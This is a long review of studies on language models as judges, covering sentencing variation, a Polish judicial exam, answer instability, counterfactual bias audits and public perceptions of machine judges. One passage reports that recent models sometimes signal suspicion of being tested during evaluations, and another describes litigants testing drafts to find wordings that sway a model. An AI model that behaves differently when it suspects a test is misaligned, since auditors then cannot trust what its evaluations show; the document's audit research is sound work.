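In sentencing, researchers can't designate a correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges, who chose sentences in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did. The study used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, and every model came closer to that average than the judges did.

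The lower variation is an advantage. If one judge would sentence an offender to four years and another would sentence him to twelve, at least one of those sentences is unjust, and the offender cannot choose his judge. The claim about accuracy is harder to accept. The study treats the average sentence as a minimal standard and argues that a model that comes closer to it than the judges do is also closer to any plausible correct sentence.

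A machine can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges typically are, and still be further from the right sentence. Suppose five judges choose 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8, and they are 2.4 years from it on average. A machine that always chooses 9 years is one year from it. If the right sentence is 10 years, the machine is also closer to that than the judges are on average. But if the right sentence is 4 years, the machine is off by 5 years and the judges by an average of 4. The judges' average sentence can never be further from the right one than the judges are on average, but a sentence that is only near that average can be.

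Averages also preserve any error that the judges share. If they all punish rape too lightly, a model that matches their average does too. And two cases aren't enough to show whether a model distinguishes well between offenders. A program that looked up the usual sentence for each crime and ignored everything else might have scored just as well.

*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study, tested models against actual court sentences. The models' sentences correlated strongly with the courts' and were similarly severe, and different models largely agreed with one another. Real cases provide a better test of whether a model responds to differences between offenders, but they don't show that the courts' sentences were right.

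### Taking the examination for judges

Many states require prospective judges to pass an examination; they don't usually compare them with an average. Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts, sets candidates 50 multiple-choice questions and then gives them two hours to write a judgment. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave the exam to three models after the human candidates had finished. The team didn't know the questions in advance, and the official examining committee marked the written judgments.

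GPT-4.1 scored 74 per cent on the multiple-choice test and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, scored 70. Claude 4 Sonnet ran out of time after 30 questions and scored 40. To pass the written part, a candidate needs at least 50 points out of 100 and must make no fundamental error. All three models failed on both counts:

| | Examining committee | GPT-4o as marker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
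| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 |

The committee gave every model zero out of 30 for its use of legal provisions. The models cited articles that didn't exist or didn't apply, and GPT-4.1 raised a legal problem that the case did not contain. The models could search past rulings and legal commentary through a system the team had built, while the human candidates relied on memory. On a separate set of 101 cases, GPT-4.1 extracted details such as filing dates and fees with about 98 per cent accuracy, but it had trouble applying the law to them.

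GPT-4o, which the team also used as a marker, gave each judgment 28 out of 30 for the same legal provisions. A court that relied on one model to certify another would have passed all three. The committee was harder to fool, but its members also found the writing convincing at first. Fluent legal prose is much weaker evidence of legal knowledge in a language model than in a person, who usually learns the two together.

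The committee also graded the reasoning, which the experiments with federal judges largely ignored, and cared about it more than the result. It judged Claude's result mostly correct but its reasons badly flawed. A study that scored only outcomes might have counted Claude's judgment as a success. Whether sound reasons matter when the result is right is disputed, but a losing party who wants to appeal has little use for a judgment that cites a non-existent law.

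Newer models might well pass the examination, but it was designed for people who already have a law degree, a professional qualification and five years of relevant experience, and who must also attend an interview. A model that passed would meet only some of Poland's requirements for a human candidate.

### What the files leave out

None of the models had to question anyone. In the car accident experiment, an earlier judge had already found the facts and fixed the damages. Each side had set out its arguments, and the file contained the full text of every case and statute cited. The war crimes file came with agreed facts. A trial judge often has to do most of this work herself, by deciding which witness to believe, noticing what a weak lawyer has failed to argue, and asking for a missing document.

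The human judges worked under artificial conditions too. They had less than an hour and no clerks or colleagues to consult, and they knew that nobody would go to prison or lose money because of their decision. In a real case, they might have caught the mistake about the date. The experiments may therefore understate how well judges follow the law, and the tidy files probably made the machines perform better than they would in real cases.

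The experiment may also have been in GPT-5's training data, since Klerman and Spamann published their study in 2024, before the model's release. When Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the file and asked which academic project it came from, it couldn't identify the project and several times wrongly named the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. This makes contamination less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a text can influence a model that can't identify it. GPT-5 also kept its perfect score when Posner and Saran reworded the instructions, though *Not ready for the bench* (2025) finds that models' interpretations of legal language are unstable.

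Newer models have since replaced all those in these studies, and a result for one version may not hold for the next. GPT-4o scored 90 per cent on the car accident case, but GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released about a year later, scored 50 per cent.

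## Audits that change one detail or repeat the same case

To test whether a detail such as the defendant's sex sways human judges, researchers have to give each version of the case file to different judges, because a judge who had read one version would recognise the other. In the war crimes experiment on sympathy, only about eight judges read each version. A language model has no memory of the previous file unless someone supplies it, so an auditor can give it the same file thousands of times and change one detail at a time.

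### How a one-detail audit works

The auditor chooses a detail that should make no legal difference, such as the defendant's sex in a theft case. She rewrites every sentence in the file that reveals it and changes nothing else. She then submits the original and the altered copy as separate requests, so that the model can't compare them, and repeats the process with many other files. Because she compares each file with its own altered copy, differences between one theft and another mostly don't affect the result.

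Suppose she does this with 1,000 files, and the model's sentences average 0.9 months less for women. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 12 months, the standard error of the average is 12/√1000, or about 0.38 months. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 1.6 months. She can be fairly sure that sex affects the sentence and that the average effect is small. But the average could come from a difference of nine months in one case out of ten and none in the rest, so she should also look at the individual pairs.

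She also has to run the unaltered files twice. If changing the defendant's sex changes the sentence in 180 files, but rerunning the original changes it in 120, much of the apparent effect is noise. The direction of the changes helps to separate a real effect from noise, which should favour women about as often as men. If 110 of the 180 changes favour women and 70 favour men, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would usually put each count between about 76 and 104.

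*JudgeSense* (2026) recommends that tests that reword a request also repeat it unchanged as a baseline. It compared how often 25 evaluator models gave the same judgment again when a request was reworded and when it was simply repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the reduction was large enough to matter in practice on only two.

As with the insurer and its red cars, finding no difference would show only that the model doesn't react to the detail itself, which isn't enough to establish counterfactual fairness.

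### Repeating the same case

A Virginia judge, James Shull, settled a hard child custody case by tossing a coin, and the state's supreme court removed him from the bench. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) tell this story in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* to introduce a test of whether language models also leave decisions partly to chance. They took 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one, changed the names, and had a model condense each into five paragraphs giving the facts and the best arguments for both sides. They then asked three leading models of 2024 which party should win, asking each question 20 times with the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, set to zero.

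| | Questions with different winners across 20 runs | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly why the answers vary at zero temperature. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that different servers may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, which can change the word a model picks when two are almost equally likely. They also tested o1, an early reasoning model whose temperature they couldn't lower, on 50 of the questions. It gave different winners on 14 of them.

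The percentages in the first column count a question as unstable even if only one run in 20 disagreed. The chance that a second run would reverse the first is more useful to a litigant. If a share *s* of runs favours one party, that chance is 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is 9.5 per cent when the runs split 19 to 1 and 42 per cent when they split 14 to 6. These cases were also unusually hard, so the models would probably be more consistent on routine ones.

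A legal expert who read pairs of the model's contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them, only a different weighing of the arguments. Human judges do that too, and these cases had divided the judges who heard them. But a judge who changed her mind every time she reread a file would have trouble explaining to the losing party why her first reading should decide the case.

Claude 3.5 was about four times as consistent as GPT-4o but agreed with the courts no more often. If a court chose the more consistent model, litigants' outcomes would depend less on chance, but the decisions would be no more accurate, at least using agreement with the courts as a rough measure.

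Newer models still give varying verdicts when they repeat the same comparison of texts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose the better of two answers to each of 50 prompts, ten times, at zero temperature. The model gave the same verdict every time on 80 per cent of the prompts. On the others, two runs contradicted each other about a third of the time, yet the overall winner never changed. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2 per cent of outcomes on single prompts changed on an identical rerun, though it also describes the total score as stable. A stable total is good enough for ranking products, but a litigant has only one case and needs the verdict in that case to be stable.

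### Sixty-five details that should not matter

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, applied the one-detail audit to criminal sentencing in China. Their dataset, JudiFair, starts from 1,100 court documents and covers 65 details, or "labels", that should not affect the sentence. Some are traits of the defendant or victim, such as sex, ethnicity and wealth. Others concern procedure, such as the judge's age, the level of the court and whether it broadcast the trial online. Altering them one at a time produced 177,100 versions of the facts. The team did not alter a detail in cases where the law makes it relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

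They used three measures. Inconsistency is the share of documents in which the model's output changes when the detail does, averaged over the labels. Bias is a consistent push in one direction, which they estimated with a regression:

ln(months in prison + 1) = effect of the document + effect of the detail + error

The first term accounts for everything particular to a case, so the second is estimated by comparing each document with its own altered copies. An effect of 0.05 would mean a prison sentence about 5 per cent longer, or roughly two extra months on three years.

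The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, shows whether the model's sentences are further from the real court's for one group than for another. Suppose the court imposed 150 months, and the model gives 100 if the defendant is a man and 200 if she is a woman. The model is biased, but it is off by 50 months in both cases, so its inaccuracy is balanced. This is the weakest of the three measures, because the court sentenced only the real defendant and nobody knows what sentence it would have given the altered one.

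Hu and colleagues tested 96 altered values, so at a 5 per cent threshold about five would look significant by chance even if the model were fair. They therefore calculated how likely chance was to produce as many significant results as they found. The calculation treats the tests as independent, which is doubtful because they all draw on the same documents.

Of 15 models run at zero temperature, 14 had more significant biases than chance would explain, and 14 had imbalanced inaccuracy. On average, changing a detail changed the output in more than 15 per cent of documents. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *JustEva*, turned the method into a toolkit that lets a developer or a court connect a model and run the audit without writing code. They tried it on three models from 2024:

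| | Output changed | Labels with significant bias | Labels with imbalanced inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | 14.2% | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.0% | 30 | 29 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 13.4% | 30 | 35 |

Chance would account for about five labels in each of the last two columns, and the counts exceed that by enough that doubts about independence don't change the conclusion. The first column is harder to interpret because it includes changes that a plain rerun would have produced, and the results of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that such changes could be common.

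The counts are also a poor guide to how large the biases are. Each comparison uses about a thousand documents, so an effect of a week or two could be statistically significant. A court deciding whether to use one of these models would need to know how many months each detail adds or subtracts, and would probably care much more about one large bias than about 30 tiny ones.

The models' general inaccuracy was a bigger problem for defendants than a bias of a few per cent. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average.

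Where the biases were significant, they tended to follow those earlier research had found in courts. The models generally gave shorter sentences to women and longer ones to people with rural household registration. Models that predicted real sentences better also showed more bias, as one would expect if they had learned the courts' habits along with the law. The level of the court was among the details with the most bias. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may treat the court's name as a clue to how serious the crime was. That makes sense for predicting a sentence but not for deciding one, since the crime is the same whichever court hears it.

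Raising the temperature made the outputs less consistent and reduced the number of significant biases. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness may hide bias. This seems right, because adding randomness to a biased judge's decisions makes the bias harder to detect without making the decisions fairer.

Most of the models were small or medium-sized and didn't reason before answering, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. But Hu and colleagues found that newer and larger models in their sample were no less biased, and that a reasoning model from DeepSeek did not do significantly better.

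### Changing a detail that should matter

A model that sentenced every thief to two years would pass every test in JudiFair. To catch it, an auditor also has to change details that should affect the sentence, such as the value of the stolen goods, and check whether it changes in the right direction.

The car accident case was a small test of both kinds because it varied how sympathetic the friends were and which law applied. GPT-5 passed both tests. GPT-4.1 correctly ignored sympathy but also ignored the difference between the two courts' rules.

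*Prompting from the bench* (2025) found a more extreme version of this in models that judged the ordinary meaning of legal terms. Some gave the same answer to almost every question, whatever the scenario, and the paper compares them to stopped clocks. All the models also gave inconsistent answers when the form of the question changed.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* measured how seven models that evaluated scientific claims responded to irrelevant and relevant edits. The irrelevant edits changed a claim's formatting, tone or word order. The relevant edits took the claim further beyond its evidence, either by widening it (a method that worked in one river basin now works in all of them) or by making it more certain ("may improve" becomes "substantially improves"). Three people checked which edits changed what the claim asserted.

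The models kept their verdicts after 94.5 per cent of the irrelevant edits, but changed them after only 31.9 per cent of the relevant ones. The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56 per cent of the relevant edits, and the worst after 9 per cent. Removing a cautious word such as "may" had the least effect, changing the verdict 21 per cent of the time.

That weakness would be serious in a court, where much can depend on whether a witness saw the defendant or thinks she saw him. But these models were grading sentences, not deciding cases, and most were small, cheap versions. Some may also have detected the change without treating it as large enough to alter the grade. The result therefore doesn't establish that an adjudicator would miss two in three relevant facts. It does show that a model's consistency under irrelevant changes is no evidence that it will respond to relevant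 ones.

### Agreement between models

It is risky to check a model's decisions by asking several other models whether they agree because, as the European Court of Human Rights study *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* puts it, "reliability is not validity". In that study, three models and three law students graded how thorough the reasoning was. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement was 0.41 among the models and only 0.09 among the students. But the correlation between each model's grades and the students' average was weak, from 0.16 to 0.33.

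The contrast is less stark than those figures suggest. The students were within one point of each other on a five-point scale 87 per cent of the time. Their coefficient was low because their scores barely varied, with nearly everything getting a 4 or a 5. The weak match between models and students is the sounder finding, though it too concerns models grading text.

GPT-5.4, which had written the reasoning, also predicted the court's rulings. With two of the three sets of instructions, it was right 77 per cent of the time, the same as a program that always answered that the state had violated the applicant's rights. With the third set, it got one more case right. More thorough reasoning was not associated with more accurate predictions.

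Models can also agree on questions that the law leaves open. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three trained examiners and 26 models mark the same answers to the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules gave no guidance, the examiners split two to one between two reasonable readings. On those questions, 22 of the models adopted the majority's reading or one close to it. A court that replaced a divided bench with a panel of models might therefore get near unanimity and lose the dissent, which later judges sometimes adopt.

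Published reliability figures need similar caution. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, calculated a standard reliability coefficient for a model that marked short answers and got 0.52. A perfect marker would also have scored 0.52, because the figure depended mostly on how much the answers varied in quality. Zhu could move the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing the mix of answers, while the marker's error rate stayed the same. To learn about the marker, an auditor has to compare its marks with correct ones or vary its instructions.

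### Are language models fit for judges' chambers?

Some American judges and scholars have proposed a more modest role for language models, in which judges ask them what a disputed word or clause means. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that the models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers" even for this. Their first objection is that the answers depend on things unrelated to meaning.

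One of their examples is a prenuptial agreement that measured the length of a marriage up to the day one spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew, and filed again years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Supporters of the method had asked an early OpenAI model, which favoured the second date by more than 100 to 1. Grimmelmann and colleagues asked a later version the same question, and it favoured the first date by more than 2 to 1.

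Their second objection is that even a perfectly consistent method may measure the wrong thing. A huge survey asking people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the sun is would give a very stable estimate, but it would only measure what those people believe. Similarly, the probability a model gives to "second" as its next word may not reflect how English speakers would understand the contract. A court could get the same answer every time by fixing one model and one wording, but it would need a reason for choosing them over others that give the opposite answer.

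The University of Alabama's *Thinking the Unthinkable* argues for consulting models about what words mean. Judges are often out of touch with everyday speech, and precedents can preserve meanings that people no longer use, whereas models have learned from vast amounts of ordinary writing. This suggests that a model might reflect what words mean, but it doesn't answer the complaint that two models disagree. A better answer is that a judge can repeat and reword the question and report how much the results vary, which she can't do with her own intuition. Judge Kevin Newsom, an early supporter of using models, ran each of his queries ten times in a later case.

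Repetition helps with the first objection, and newer models may vary less than the old ones in these examples. To answer the second objection, which repetition does not address, supporters would have to show that models' answers match how the relevant people understand the words. In *Prompting from the bench*, the match with human judgments was moderate at best.

### From the test to the courtroom

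An audit tests one version of a model, under one set of instructions, on files that nobody wrote to influence the model. Each of those conditions can change once a court starts using the system.

The supplier may update the model, and the prenuptial agreement example shows that an answer can reverse completely between versions. A court would therefore have to repeat the audit after every update and forbid the supplier from changing the model without notice.

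The parties will also learn to write for the model. A litigant with access to it could run his own audit, testing different drafts of his argument and filing one that wins. Suppose a harmless rewording turns a losing case into a winning one 5 per cent of the time. An auditor would report that the model is 95 per cent steady. But a litigant who tried 20 drafts would have a 64 per cent chance of finding one that worked (1 − 0.95²⁰), if the drafts succeeded or failed independently. In practice they would tend to fail together, so the true chance would be lower, but litigants who could test more drafts would still have an advantage.

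An audit can also test whether an adjudicator changes its verdict when someone argues with it after the decision. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested how readily nine models did this under increasing pressure. It gives the example of someone who appeals against an automated moderation decision, perhaps with another model arguing for them. An auditor must know the right answer to tell whether a changed verdict corrects a mistake or introduces one. Appeals are pointless unless the adjudicator is willing to change its verdict, but if it yields to persistence alone, it rewards stubbornness.

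A model may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Recent models' outputs sometimes mention this suspicion during safety evaluations, though it doesn't necessarily affect their behaviour. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that it was taking part in an experiment, its decisions didn't change. But GPT-4o is a much older model, and a legal audit can easily look artificial. JudiFair, for instance, adds facts that Chinese judgments rarely mention, such as a party's sexual orientation. If a model recognised why such a fact was there, the fact might influence its decision less than it would in a real case.

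A court could reduce these problems by continuing the audit after it adopts the system. Each week, it could copy a random sample of real filings, change one detail in each copy, and run the copies alongside the originals. The copies would go to the current version of the model, contain whatever phrasing the parties had learned to use, and look much like ordinary cases. Only the original's result would count, so the copies would affect no litigant. If the changed detail was relevant, a lawyer would have to say what the new result should be. Where lawyers disagreed, the audit could show that the decision had changed, but not whether it should have.

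## How onlookers rate human and machine judges

People might reject a machine judge even if it passed every audit. Researchers mostly test this with vignette experiments, in which people read a short invented case, varied at random, and rate it. Most of these experiments find a human-AI fairness gap, meaning that readers rate the same decision as less fair when they believe a machine made it.

Chen and colleagues wrote their three cases about John Smith for an experiment of this kind. He is denied a refund in one, kept in jail until his trial in another, and given the maximum sentence of fifteen years in the third. In September 2020, 1,710 Americans, matched to the country's mix of age, gender, race and politics, each read one version of one case. The decider was either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent. Some readers learned that Smith had a hearing, which in the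 algorithm's case meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words. Some learned that the decider had used a flowchart that anyone could follow and rerun with different facts, while others read that the reasoning was too complex to describe in simple terms. Readers then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the procedure was fair.

On average, they rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower than the human. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points and a flowchart by 0.31. The regression results imply these averages for each case:

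| | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 |

Readers rated the human arbitrator who refused Smith a refund lower than the algorithm that sent him to prison for fifteen years. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Readers may also have been partly rating the result. Smith seems to deserve his refund, but in the criminal case he admits to a robbery in which somebody died.

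The gap grows from about a third of a point for the refund to just over half a point for the sentence, but chance could easily explain the increase. The experiment was too small to show whether people object more to a machine when the stakes are higher or the question is moral.

A second experiment, in March 2021, used only the bail case and had 5,086 participants. On average, they rated the human 0.58 points fairer than the algorithm, with a standard error of 0.05, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But it is modest, with averages of about 4.8 for the human and 4.2 for the algorithm, both slightly on the fair side of the scale. If one randomly chosen reader rated the human and another rated the algorithm, the human would get the higher rating only about 59 per cent of the time, with ties split evenly.

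### Can a better procedure make up for a machine?

Chen and colleagues argue that a court could offset the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine judges by adding features that people value to the machine's procedure. Their main evidence is that they found no significant difference in fairness ratings between an algorithm that holds a hearing and uses a flowchart and a human who does neither.

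The regression results from the second experiment show how this happens. A human judge who holds no hearing scores 4.592, averaged over readers who saw a flowchart and readers who did not. A flowchart adds 0.342 to a human's rating, so subtracting half of that gives 4.42 for a judge with neither feature. An algorithm that holds a hearing scores 4.302 on the same basis. A flowchart adds 0.261 to an algorithm's rating, and half of that brings the algorithm with both features to 4.43. The same method gives the other averages, assuming that the effects of a hearing and a flowchart simply add up:

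| | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.42 | 3.95 |
| Hearing only | 4.78 | 4.17 |
| Flowchart only | 4.76 | 4.21 |
| Both | 5.12 | 4.43 |

A hearing added about 0.23 points to the algorithm's rating and 0.36 to the human's, and the difference between those two effects may be due to chance. This is good evidence that people don't regard a hearing before a machine as meaningless. The true difference between the ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 could be larger than it looks, because with about 626 readers per version, the experiment could have missed a difference of 0.2 points.

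But the human scores higher in every row. When both the human and the machine hold a hearing and explain their reasoning, the gap is 0.69 points. Better procedure can therefore offset the machine's lower rating only when the human procedure is poor. That may be the right comparison for a claim that an official would otherwise decide from the papers without a clear explanation, because the court can't afford anything better, but not for a defendant who would otherwise have appeared before a judge who explained her decision.

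The hearing also raised the ratings even though Smith lost with or without it and readers never learned whether anything he said had made a difference. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a court could exploit this by holding sham hearings.

A flowchart could accurately explain a tool like the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points, but not a language model. The model can write reasons for its decision, but nobody can use them to work out what it would have decided on different facts. Explaining a machine completely can also help people game it if it relies on indirect signs. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a driver who knows that a robot judge fines the owners of flashy cars more heavily paints hers black and goes on speeding.

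### Why readers mark the machine down

Readers also estimated how often the decider was correct, and rated how thoroughly it had considered the facts, how well it had understood Smith's perspective, and whether Smith would feel he'd had a good chance to make his case. Chen and colleagues used these answers in a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect works through a particular belief. If beliefs about accuracy explained the whole gap, readers who thought the human and the algorithm equally accurate would rate them equally fair.

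In the second experiment, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, understanding for 12 per cent and voice for only 2 per cent. A machine may never understand a defendant as another person can, but it could become more accurate. Chen and colleagues therefore think the gap could disappear, or even reverse, where algorithms can be shown to decide better.

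The analysis is exploratory, however, because the experiment randomised who decided the case but not what readers believed about the decider. Someone who dislikes the idea of a machine judge may call it both unfair and inaccurate, without either opinion causing the other. The team adjusted for readers' trust in legal authorities, but no data could rule out every other influence on both answers. Readers also rated fairness before they answered the other questions, so some may have been justifying a rating they had already given.

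Readers of the bail case also saw the algorithm and the human described in the same words, as able to predict "to a very high degree of accuracy". They still thought the algorithm was less accurate, so a court can't expect to close the gap by saying that its algorithm is accurate.

In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed 179 Americans ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of how likely the applicant was to repay. Some participants believed a credit analyst had made the predictions, and the rest believed a statistical model had. After each prediction, all participants learned whether the applicant had repaid, so they could see how accurate the predictions were. Six predictions were right, and four wrongly indicated that a reliable borrower would default.

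The model and the analyst had identical records, but participants rated the model as less fair, by about a third of a standard deviation, and less accurate. Their ratings were similar until the first mistake. This weakens the hope that proof of accuracy would be enough, at least for a machine that is only as good as the human it replaces. A machine that rarely made a visible mistake might do better, but most legal disputes have no outcome from which to compile a record of accuracy.

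About half the participants saw four mistakes that were all about women. In this group, the first mistake lowered opinions of the model significantly more than opinions of the analyst. Among participants who saw mistakes about both sexes, the difference was not significant. Mok and colleagues conclude that people judge a machine more harshly than a human for the same bias. The evidence is thin, because each of the four groups had only about 45 people, and one mistake about one woman barely reveals a pattern. But the written comments support the conclusion. Several participants called the model sexist, while two who had seen the analyst predict that every woman would default described the analyst as fair. If that double standard is common, a court that published an honest audit of its machine could lose public support to judges whose biases are harder to measure.

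### Divorces, simple and painful

Yalcin, Themeli and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, asked Americans to imagine that they and their spouse had agreed to divorce, and that either an experienced local judge or a fully automated system would handle the case. In the simple version, the couple shared everything equally. A technically complex version added unequal shares of property, a mortgage and an inheritance, and an emotionally complex one added details such as the spouse's mental health problems.

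Across two experiments with 1,822 people, readers expected the machine to be faster and cheaper than the human judge but trusted it less. In the larger experiment, trust averaged 6.58 for the human judge and 5.65 for the machine on a nine-point scale. Readers' willingness to take the case to court fell much further, from 8.3 with the human judge to 5.4 with the machine on an eleven-point scale. Yalcin and colleagues warn that machine judges could therefore discourage people from using the courts. But readers didn't have to weigh the machine against a long wait or a large bill, as many real couples would.

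Trust in the machine was lowest in the emotionally complex case, but the extra distrust was small. When Yalcin and colleagues pooled their three studies, with 3,039 people, the type of judge accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in trust, and the interaction between the type of judge and the type of case accounted for about 0.3 per cent. Chen and colleagues' first experiment, which found about the same gap between human and machine judges for refunds, bail and sentencing, could easily have missed an effect of that size, and its estimates lean in the same direction. Together, the studies suggest that the nature of the case matters a little, but much less than whether a human decides it. The extra distrust also didn't make readers significantly less willing to file the case.

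### Who wants an impartial judge?

Some people prefer a human decider even though they think a machine would be more impartial. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can't Be Charmed*, asked about 120 people to imagine applying for a job at two companies, one where a manager would decide and one where an AI system would. Participants thought the AI would be more impartial, but 77 per cent preferred the manager. They also thought, on average, that they would have a better chance of getting the job with the manager. One participant explained that a machine would not take their charm into account.

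In another experiment, 369 people chose between an impartial AI and a human with known prejudices to make decisions about jobs, layoffs, loans and university places. The human was chosen by 63 per cent of people when the prejudices favoured them, 19 per cent when the prejudices counted against them, and 37 per cent when they didn't know whether the prejudices would help or hurt them.

None of these decisions took place in court, and participants were simply told that the AI was impartial. But the results show why a preference for a human judge is weak evidence that human judges are fairer. A litigant may prefer a human judge because he expects to charm her, and his opponent could reasonably object to that.

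The results may also help explain differences between groups. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that Kim and Peng (2024) found a general aversion to AI judges in the United States, but more approval among racial and ethnic minorities than among the majority. People who expect human judges to be prejudiced against them have less to lose if a machine decides instead, though the groups could differ for other reasons. An average rating for the whole population hides such differences, and the people most likely to suffer from a biased judge may be a small part of that population.

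### Studies that found no gap

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, found no preference for human judges in two experiments in Japan, where citizens and professional judges decide serious criminal cases together. In December 2023, they asked about 1,700 people in each experiment to imagine serving on such a case. One case concerned a woman who had killed her husband, and the other a man who had killed his mother. Half read that the judge favoured prison and an AI favoured a suspended sentence, and the other half read the reverse. Participants then rated their own view from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

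Participants' answers were not significantly harsher in either experiment when the judge favoured prison, so there was no clear evidence that they deferred more to the judge. Their answers did depend on the killer's situation, averaging 3.4 when the husband had been violent and 5.2 when he had been chronically ill.

Watamura and colleagues conclude that jurors may give the judge and the AI equal weight, but the results are just as consistent with jurors ignoring both. In either case, swapping the two recommendations wouldn't change a juror's answer, because opposing recommendations cancel out when they are weighted equally. A group in which the judge and the AI agreed would have shown whether their advice had any influence. A group that received no recommendations wouldn't have, since its answers would match those of the other participants in either case. The team also excluded about half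 of the participants for failing a check that they had read the case properly, so the results may not hold for less attentive people.

Also, unlike the Americans who read about John Smith, these participants had the final say, and the AI only advised them. A juror could find an AI's advice useful and still object to an AI that decided alone. Watamura and colleagues offer other explanations, including greater familiarity with AI since the release of ChatGPT. They also suspect that researchers are more likely to publish studies that find an aversion to algorithms. If so, the published studies make the gap look more consistent than it is.

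Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, asked whether a punishment seems more likely to deter people when an AI imposes it. One offender got two hours of community service for not picking up after a dog, and another got a year in prison for setting fire to dry grass. Readers thought the dog owner's punishment would deter others more if an AI had imposed it, but they saw no such difference for the fire. They rated the dog owner's punishment as equally fair whether an AI or a human imposed it.

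That doesn't contradict the fairness gap, because the study asked about the fairness of the punishment, not of the procedure. It also had only 209 participants, whom students had recruited among their friends, relatives and fellow students. If their ratings varied as much as those of Chen and colleagues' readers, the study could easily have missed a half-point gap even with its whole sample. Deterrence doesn't show that people accept an authority either, since they may obey a machine only because they don't expect it to listen to excuses.

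Yalcin and colleagues discuss a Dutch survey by Natali Helberger and others (2020) that found the opposite: people often considered automated deciders fairer than human ones. The survey asked about the fairness of automated decisions in general, whereas the divorce experiments measured a broader idea of trust in a particular court case. The studies also took place in different countries. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Yalcin and colleagues add that people in countries with distrusted courts might welcome a machine judge more readily than Americans do.

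### What a bystander's rating can show

John Smith always loses in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so the experiments measure how people feel about losing to a machine. That is a reasonable choice, since a court most needs the losing side to accept its decisions, but it leaves open whether people would object to a machine that had ruled for Smith. The gap in trust does not depend entirely on losing, however, because readers who imagined a divorce trusted the machine less even though they didn't learn how the case would end.

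The age of the ratings is a more serious problem. Chen and colleagues collected theirs in 2020 and 2021, and the divorce and job experiments also came out before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Participants then had to imagine a machine that could hold a hearing, whereas many people have since talked to a chatbot. That experience could have made people more comfortable with a machine judge, or more aware that a fluent answer can be wrong.

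Newer studies suggest that the gap persists. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) again found that people considered machine decisions less fair than human ones. Their experiments, which had 7,651 participants, mainly tested adding a human reviewer. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with 264 participants in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. But to find out whether the gap is shrinking, researchers would have to put the same cases to similar samples of people several years apart.

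Reading about an invented case for a few minutes also can't show someone what it is like to be a party. The reader has no money or freedom at stake and doesn't have to explain a painful marriage to a computer. Onlookers' opinions still matter because courts depend on support from a public that mostly isn't in court. But the warning that people may be less willing to obey a machine judge rests on earlier research into human courts. The people who read about John Smith had no court order to obey, so their ratings can't show whether they would have complied.

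## What people who bear the decision say

Researchers have interviewed people about their own court cases since at least the 1970s, but the judges in those cases have always been human. One of their main questions is whether the litigants who call a court fair are simply the ones who won. To find out, researchers record what each person won or lost, ask how fairly the court treated them, and estimate how well each factor predicts satisfaction when the other is held constant.

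For *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience*, Tyler (1984) interviewed defendants in traffic and misdemeanour courts. Once he accounted for how fair they thought the procedure and the result were, the result itself explained none of the remaining differences in their attitudes to judges and courts.

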